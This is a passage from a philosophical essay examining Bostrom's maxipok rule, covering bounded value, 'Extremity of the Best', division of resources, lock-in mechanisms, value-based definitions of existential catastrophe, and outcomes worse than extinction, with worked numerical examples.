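The reader who defended convergence doubts that many beings would live lives worse than nothing, because they could choose to die, but makes an exception for cases where someone creates suffering to threaten altruists. The option of dying may be a good reason to think vast hells unlikely, but it is too weak to establish that their probability is below 10⁻²². A defender of bounded value would do better to put a limit on badness as well. She would then have to accept that, beyond some point, adding billions more victims to a hell makes it hardly any worse.

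### When only the best uses of resources matter

A future could also be nearly worthless by comparison. If the best way to use matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than ordinary good uses do, a civilization that filled the available space with pleasant but ordinary lives would achieve less than a thousandth of what was possible. Its future would be much closer in value to extinction than to the best future. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium" and the underlying claim Extremity of the Best.

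They make the claim testable by considering how efficiently future civilizations are likely to use resources, measured as moral value per unit of resources, assuming no near-term extinction. They then compare two groups of uses. The first contains every use with positive value except those at least 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile. The second contains only uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best one. The claim is true if the first group's average efficiency is less than a thousandth of the second's. For example, if the second group averages 5,000 units, the claim is true when the first averages 2 but false when it averages 50, which is a hundredth of 5,000.

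Nearly every possible arrangement of matter has no value, so the best one is far better than almost all others. This doesn't show that likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because future people won't arrange matter at random. MacAskill and Assadi note that almost no arrangement of matter is a working car, yet General Motors makes cars.

Physical limits on computation probably cap efficiency, at least if value depends on computation. There is also no reason to expect the smooth curves that statisticians often use for extreme quantities. Some uses have negative value, and some future people may deliberately aim for the best or the worst. Even if such a curve fits, its exact shape matters a lot. For example, in a lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, the 99.9th percentile is about 22 times the median if the bell curve's standard deviation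 is 1, about 480 times if it is 2, and over 10,000 times if it is 3.

Some evidence comes from human experience, and it bears most directly on hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Dostoevsky described moments of epileptic bliss for which one could give up ten years. In one survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests a wide spread in intensity, but reaching a factor of a thousand would take ten successive doublings.

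Weber-Fechner laws suggest the opposite. Under these laws, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so a thousandfold increase adds only about ten times as much as one doubling. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings behave similarly. But the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding any newborn is vastly better than eating ice cream.

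Choices between imagined lives offer a more direct test. Suppose you could have either ten years as good as the best moments of your life, or three days of the best experience possible for any being, with the rest of the ten years neutral. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so if the best possible experience were much more than 1,200 times as good as your own best moments, the three days would contain more value. MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are either better or not clearly worse.

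But what someone can imagine is weak evidence if they have never had such an experience. Humans also faced little evolutionary pressure to feel joy as intense as their pain, because an animal can lose all its prospects of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time. Other kinds of beings might therefore have joys as good as our worst suffering is bad.

If value also includes things like satisfying preferences or appreciating beauty, it is even harder to say whether the best examples are a thousand times better than ordinary ones. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the whole claim, which seems right given the evidence, but agnosticism is not enough to support a commitment to maxipok.

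### Dividing the universe

Even if only valorium matters, the future could have an intermediate value, because different groups may control different parts of the universe. If a group that produces valorium controls some share of all resources and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future achieves about that share of the possible value. The share could be anywhere between 0 and 1. One person may also divide her own resources, spending part on what is truly best and the rest on herself. MacAskill and Assadi think such divisions undermine all three arguments for Dichotomy, including, if some groups produce bad things, the one from a ceiling on value.

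Small changes in how resources are divided between groups could matter a great deal. Raising the valuable share from 50% to 51% increases K by 2%, which is worth as much as lowering the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8.2%. But this shift would not drastically change humanity's potential, so it does not count as reducing existential risk.

The reader of Forethought's summary objects that division could support Dichotomy instead, because the differences between vast numbers of groups would average out and most futures would have about the same total value. If groups have equal territory and each has an independent 50% chance of producing valorium, the standard deviation of the share of territory that produces it is 25 percentage points with four groups and half a point with 10,000.

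The objection holds if the chances are independent and nobody can change them. But many groups may inherit their values from the same culture or the same AI systems. If an early decision raises every group's chance from 50% to 51%, K rises by 2% however many groups there are. The reader thinks the average would be hard to influence, which is the main point of disagreement. Having many groups makes the total more predictable, but we may still be able to affect it.

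Cotton-Barratt thinks that this strict form of Dichotomy was implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects, if they move us away from the best outcomes, leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as we could otherwise have had. He would count such lock-ins as existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not. A claim about most lock-ins may be enough for setting priorities, but someone choosing between Pause and Build now needs to know whether her case is an exception.

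### Mixing the theories

Nobody knows which of these claims are true, and MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty weakens Dichotomy. Suppose you think futures are equally likely to fall into two clusters or to be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Your overall distribution then has substantial probability in the middle, because averaging the two possibilities fills in the gap between the clusters.

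A chooser can still follow maxipok without being certain of Dichotomy. In the three-option example, suppose that if Dichotomy is true, K is about 83.3 under both Pause and Build now. Pause then beats Build now by 5 points, because it is safer. If Dichotomy is false, the original values apply and Pause loses by 13.6. With a probability c that Dichotomy is true, Pause has the higher expected value if

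5c > 13.6 × (1 − c),

which means c must be above about 73%.

This assumes that the stakes are the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi acknowledge that averaging isn't enough, because the best futures might be far better if Dichotomy is true. If the stakes are ten times as large if Dichotomy is true, Pause gains 50 points instead of 5, and c needs to be only about 21%. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is improbable could still have good reason to act as if it were true.

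Defending this reasoning requires comparing amounts of value between different moral theories. For example, someone might argue that societies converge only if there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, and that less is at stake without such facts. MacAskill and Assadi answer that societies could fail to converge even if the facts exist, because people can ignore them or commit in advance to other goals. The reader of the forum summary rejects the claim that less is at stake without such facts, because people who deny them can still think it matters enormously to help the poor.

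For bounded value, MacAskill and Assadi try several ways of putting two theories on one scale. One is to assume that the theories agree on the distance from the best possible outcome to the worst, from the best to zero, or from the worst to zero. Another is to give their values the same variance. A third is to pick some ordinary difference, such as a stubbed toe, and assume that it matters equally in both. None of these methods makes the best futures better if value has a reasonable limit than if it has none in principle. Appealing to higher stakes therefore doesn't save this argument for Dichotomy.

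The argument from high stakes works better for Extremity of the Best. If the theories have the same variance or assign the same value to the stubbed toe, the best futures are much better when the claim is true. But the same reasoning favors ever more extreme versions of the claim. Suppose you give a probability of 1% to the view that the best uses are 1,000 times better than the rest, 0.1% to a factor of 100,000 and 0.01% to a factor of ten billion. Multiplying each factor by its probability gives 10, 100 and a million. The least likely view dominates, and a still more extreme one would dominate it. Anyone who relies on high stakes to support Dichotomy therefore faces the fanaticism that a limit on value was supposed to prevent.

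### What could last

A defender of maxipok might give up Dichotomy and argue instead that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. But as the previous section explained, a person who thinks all lesser changes fade should maximize the survival of human-originating civilization instead. MacAskill and Assadi add that this rule would no longer support work on AI alignment, because machines that replaced humanity would continue the civilization and their bad values would fade like everyone else's. Few followers of maxipok want to give up alignment work, which Toby Ord ranks as the highest priority.

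MacAskill and Assadi think that lesser changes could last too, mainly because of two mechanisms of lock-in. One is an AGI system that enforces a constitution indefinitely and restores earlier copies of itself if its goals drift.

The reader of the forum summary gives two reasons for doubt. First, an AGI would keep learning, and new evidence could change its concepts of "freedom" or "harm", which would change the constitution's meaning even if every word stayed the same. Second, rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, so over a long enough time the system might escape its own rules by chance.

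Such small chances matter over the billion years that Bostrom assumes for life on Earth. A regime has an even chance of lasting that long only if its probability of ending is below about 7 in 100 million per century. No human institution has come near such stability. Backups help only against the failures their designers thought of.

But a regime can affect a decision without lasting for the whole future. In the three-option example, K is 23% lower under Pause than under Build now, and a loss of 6.25% is enough to reverse the choice. If value accumulates evenly over a billion years and the loss ends when the regime does, the regime would have to last about 270 million years to reverse the choice. A regime that lasted one million years would reduce K by only about 0.02%, and Pause would still be clearly better.

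The second mechanism, the first division of space, could work without one system controlling everyone, but it depends on star systems being easy to defend. MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons why they might be. Attackers would have to travel and aim precisely across light-years, while defenders could surround themselves with protective clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Even if a group kept its territory, its values could change, and with them how it used that territory.

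Even short-lived power could determine who is in charge when AGI arrives. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who can at first hold power for only ten years, but uses that time to find ways to hold it for another twenty. If AGI arrives during those twenty years, he can use it to make his rule permanent. On this account, whether a dictatorship fades depends less on how stable it is at the start than on which technologies arrive before it falls. Anyone comparing Pause with Build now would therefore need to ask who is likely to hold power when AGI arrives under each option.

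## Where the line between catastrophe and an acceptable outcome falls

A permanent dictatorship might leave humanity with 5% of the value it could otherwise have achieved, or with 50%. Someone who follows maxipok has to classify each of these futures as either an existential catastrophe or an OK outcome, because the rule has no third category.

Bostrom's wording draws only a rough line between catastrophe and an acceptable outcome. To count as existential, a catastrophe that leaves humanity alive must destroy its potential in a "drastic" way. A flawed realization of that potential must be "dismally" flawed, which he explains as achieving only a small part of the value otherwise available. He counts it as a success if humanity realizes "a reasonably large part of its potential" before dying out because the universe runs down. By these descriptions, achieving 5% of the available value is a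 catastrophe and 50% probably is not, but 20% could be either.

### Moving the line

So far, every future worth 40 or more has counted as OK in the three-option example. We can raise that minimum and see how likely each option is to reach it.

| Minimum value that counts as OK | Build now | Pause | Single project | Choice under maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 90% | 96% | 80% | Pause |
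| Above 40, up to 50 | 90% | 46% | 80% | Build now |
| Above 50, up to 60 | 60% | 46% | 80% | Single project |
| Above 60, up to 90 | 60% | 46% | 0% | Build now |
| Above 90, up to 100 | 60% | 0% | 0% | Build now |

Each option ranks first in at least one row of the table, although the futures and their probabilities are the same in every row. If the minimum rises from 40 to 41, Pause drops from first place to last, because it has a 50% chance of leading to a future worth exactly 40. Leximin and expected value don't use the line, so their rankings stay the same. Someone who already favors an option could pick the line that makes it win, so she should choose the line before she looks at the table.

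Bostrom defines two of his four classes of existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent stagnation, in purely descriptive terms. Only the other two, flawed realization and subsequent ruination, require a value judgement. Suppose that in the future worth 40, people live pleasantly but never reach technological maturity. That future is still permanent stagnation, and therefore a catastrophe, so the risk under Pause is 54% instead of 4%.

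The chooser may simply be unsure where the line is. Bostrom suggests treating uncertainty about values much like uncertainty about facts. A situation can be an existential risk even if we know exactly what will happen, as long as we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. Let q be the probability that a future worth 40 is a catastrophe, and suppose that a future worth 50 is certainly OK. The chance of an OK outcome under Pause is then

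0.96 − 0.50q,

which equals the 90% for Build now when q is 12%. To choose Pause, she has to be at least 88% sure that a future worth 40 is good enough.

If she has no idea where the line is, she might treat every position from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Averaging over the positions gives these chances of an OK outcome:

- Build now: 0.50 × 90% + 0.50 × 60% = 75%
- Pause: 0.40 × 96% + 0.50 × 46% = 61.4%
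- Single project: 0.60 × 80% = 48%

These percentages match the expected values of the three options because a future worth 40 is OK if the line is at 40 or below, which has a probability of 40%, and the same holds for every other value. So a follower of maxipok who is completely unsure where the line is ranks the options by expected value. If she rules out every position above 45 and treats the rest as equally likely, Pause ranks first, but by less than half a percentage point.

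### Definitions by lost value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) try to draw the line more precisely in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They start with the simplest definition, which counts only the end of our descendants' existence, and test it on a totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. Under the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took over. Bostrom's definition correctly picks out the takeover.

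In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's second case, a regime takes over and humanity has a slight chance of escaping it. They find Bostrom's definition unclear in this case because the takeover is just the kind of event we should try to prevent, but if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape, and losing the chance of escape would be a second one.

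The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, develops this idea and uses extinction as the yardstick. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C happens) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X happens)],

where V is the value of the future, E(V) its expected value on the present evidence, X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α a large fraction. Greaves would accept an α of 90% but also finds 50% reasonable. She thinks it appropriate that α is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

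Suppose the decision-maker in the three-option example expects the future to be worth 75. With extinction at 0, an event is a catastrophe if it leaves less than 7.5 when α is 90%, or less than 37.5 when α is 50%. A future worth 40 is OK at both values of α, so maxipok still favors Pause. But if she expected the future to be worth 90, the line at an α of 50% would rise to 45, and she would have to choose Build now. Optimists must therefore count more futures as catastrophes than pessimists, even if both use the same α. Both groups also have to estimate the expected value of the future to draw the line, although maxipok was meant to make that unnecessary.

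Definitions of this kind classify events, but maxipok requires classifying whole futures, and an event can be a catastrophe even if some of the futures that follow it go well. Suppose that after a takeover there is a 40% chance that people escape and do as well as if it had never happened, and that the future is worthless if nobody escapes. The takeover destroys 60% of the expected value, so it is a catastrophe when α is 50%. Now compare an option with a 10% risk of this takeover and an option with an 8% risk of extinction. The first has a higher probability of catastrophe but only a 6% probability of a worthless future, because people escape in 40% of takeovers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an escape an "existential eucatastrophe", a sudden large gain in expected value.

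Maxipok therefore works better with another definition that Greaves considers, in which an existential catastrophe destroys a large fraction of the value the future would actually have had. She finds it a little strange that a trivial act could then count as a catastrophe. Helping someone across the road, for example, would count if it changed which people were later born and one of them became a permanent dictator. Followers of maxipok can ignore this problem, because they only have to decide whether a future with that dictator is OK, not which event in it counts as the catastrophe.

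### Whether bad lock-ins already count

Where the line falls also affects the objection that maxipok ignores how good the surviving futures are. Cotton-Barratt suspects that most harmful lock-ins leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, those lock-ins count as existential catastrophes, and a follower of maxipok already tries to prevent most of the lasting harms that MacAskill and Assadi worry about. The two acknowledge in their Forethought article that improving values and institutions might sometimes prevent existential catastrophes.

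How much of the objection this answers depends on what share of lock-ins fall below the line. Suppose that lock-ins below it leave 5% of the possible value on average, and the others leave 50%. If 80% of lock-ins are below the line, they account for

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) ≈ 88%

of the expected loss. If only half are below it, the figure is about 66%. In both cases, a foundation that fights only existential catastrophes would be working on most of the problem.

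But the defense doesn't cover the cases that made the objection persuasive. Strong World Government keeps 95% of the value of civilization, far above a 10% line, yet it is still the better choice under maxipok because it removes a 1% risk of extinction. The equally divided universe that Cotton-Barratt accepts as an exception keeps about 50%. In the three-option example, even the worst surviving future is worth 40% of the best.

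MacAskill and Assadi ask why anyone who counts catastrophes without extinction should count only the drastic ones. One could raise the line until it catches the world government too. With the line at 96% of the value of a future without such a government, forming it would be certain to end in "catastrophe", and maxipok would correctly advise against it. However, all the variation in value that used to lie among OK outcomes would now lie among catastrophes, where maxipok ignores it as well. The following two options illustrate this:

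| Option | Extinction (value 0) | Future worth 95 | Future worth 100 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50 |
| Second | 0% | 51% | 49% | about 97 |

With the line at 96, maxipok selects the first option, because it has a 50% chance of an OK outcome and the second has 49%. This choice brings a 50% chance of extinction for a gain of one percentage point in the chance of an OK outcome. Wherever the line is, futures on the same side of it can differ in value.

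### What a value-based line costs

A line at 10% also needs a reference point. Cotton-Barratt compares a lock-in with the worlds we could have had without it. Comparing it with the best feasible future instead can change the estimated risk enormously. For example, MacAskill's figures are an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and an average surviving future worth 10% of the best feasible one. We would get roughly that average if one surviving future in twenty were close to the best and the others were worth about 5% of it.

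If the reference point is the average surviving future, the line is at 1% of the best feasible value. Every surviving future is above it, so the existential risk is 20%. If the reference point is the best feasible future, only one surviving future in twenty is above the line, so the chance of an OK outcome is 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% and the existential risk is 96%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition the second way. On their reading, the definition measures us against the best future we could hope for, so missing out on a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe.

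Two people can therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still report very different probabilities of existential catastrophe. In the three-option example, one says the risk under Pause is 4% and the other says 54%, only because they disagree about whether a future worth 40 is acceptable. If they don't notice this, they may argue about forecasts when they disagree about values. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study existential risk, similarly argues that abstract and ambiguous definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions, which can distort which risks people prioritize.

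The earlier surveys of experts don't help much with a value-based line either, because their questions were about deaths, extinction or a severe loss of human power. To say whether a regime would leave 9% or 11% of the possible value, an expert would need a theory of what is valuable as well as a forecast of how people would live. She would only have to place each future on the right side of the line, whereas calculating expected value would require an exact value for each, but for futures close to the line the two tasks are equally hard.

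One remedy is to describe the most important catastrophes in concrete terms. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three kinds: a world without humans, a world in which civilization has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world locked into a terrible form of civilization "with little or no value". Forecasters can estimate the probability of the first two without deciding how good anything is. For the third, they could estimate, for example, the probability that a single dictatorship rules the world for a million years. Greaves points out that anyone who replaces value terms with descriptions relies on her own beliefs about which cases matter, which others may not share. But if forecasters gave a separate probability for each kind of future, readers could decide for themselves which ones count as catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly recommend using the term "extinction risk" when one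 means only extinction.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

Catastrophes can differ from each other even more than OK outcomes do. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people and generations they affect and how badly. Existential risks are those that affect all or almost all future generations with at least "crushing" severity, which includes death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. In a note, he sets aside conditions worse than death, a further grade he calls "hellish severity". Permanent mass suffering is therefore an existential catastrophe in his sense, but maxipok gives it no more weight than painless extinction.

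Maxipok minimizes the probability of any existential catastrophe, which is different from minimizing the probability of the very worst outcome. Suppose that option A has a 10% chance of extinction, while option B has a 3% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent mass suffering. Maxipok favors B, because its total risk is 5%. Minimizing the probability of the worst outcome favors A, which has no chance of permanent mass suffering. Maximin and leximin also favor A, because its worst possible outcome is extinction and B's is worse.

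A and B do not tie under maximin, so someone who uses maxipok only as a tie-breaker can't use it to choose between them. They would tie again if A also had some risk of permanent mass suffering, say 1%. Maxipok would still select B, because B's total risk is 5% and A's is 11%. But the cautious argument for a tie-breaker was that a person who can't improve the worst case can at least make it less likely. The worst case is now permanent suffering, which is half as likely under A as under B, so this argument favors A. Leximin over equally likely states favors A for the same reason. The cautious argument therefore supports maxipok only if all catastrophes are equally bad.

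Bostrom denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, and notes that one could even be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. Maxipok doesn't distinguish between better and worse catastrophes. If the only choice is between certain extinction and certain permanent suffering, it ranks them equal because neither has any chance of an OK outcome. It also requires choosing a 99.9% chance of permanent suffering and a 0.1% chance of an OK outcome over certain, painless extinction.

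Minimizing only the probability of permanent mass suffering has the opposite problem. Someone following this rule would choose certain extinction over an excellent future with a one-in-a-billion risk of such suffering. Maximin and leximin lead to the same choice. The rule also requires a line between suffering that belongs in the worst category and suffering that doesn't. MacAskill and Assadi argue that one could always make a hellish future worse by making it bigger. If the category includes hells of every size, someone following the rule would choose a 1.9% risk of a hell that fills a galaxy over a 2% risk of one that fills a single solar system.

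Some definitions of existential catastrophe count a future with immense suffering as OK. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but by then the sadist is dead and life has returned to normal. This could reduce expected value as much as extinction would, so a definition based only on expected value would count it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to require a permanent loss, partly because she considers the case unrealistic and wants the concept to focus on real dangers. A follower of maxipok who adopts her definition would have to call this future OK. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* avoids the problem by treating existential and suffering catastrophes as distinct but overlapping categories.

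Greaves also notes that using extinction as the benchmark is controversial. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering may not think extinction is very bad, or bad at all. If they define an existential catastrophe as anything about as bad as extinction, the term may cover events they hardly mind, so they would need a different benchmark.

A chooser who wants to keep most of maxipok's simplicity can add a third grade of outcome. Let an OK outcome be worth 1, extinction 0 and permanent mass suffering −h. In the original version of the example, the expected utilities are

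0.90 for A, and 0.95 − 0.02h for B.

A and B are equally good when h is 2.5, meaning that permanent mass suffering is two and a half times as bad as an OK future is good. B is better if h is lower, and A is better if h is higher. She has to estimate h and the separate probabilities of extinction and permanent suffering, whereas maxipok requires only the total of those two probabilities.
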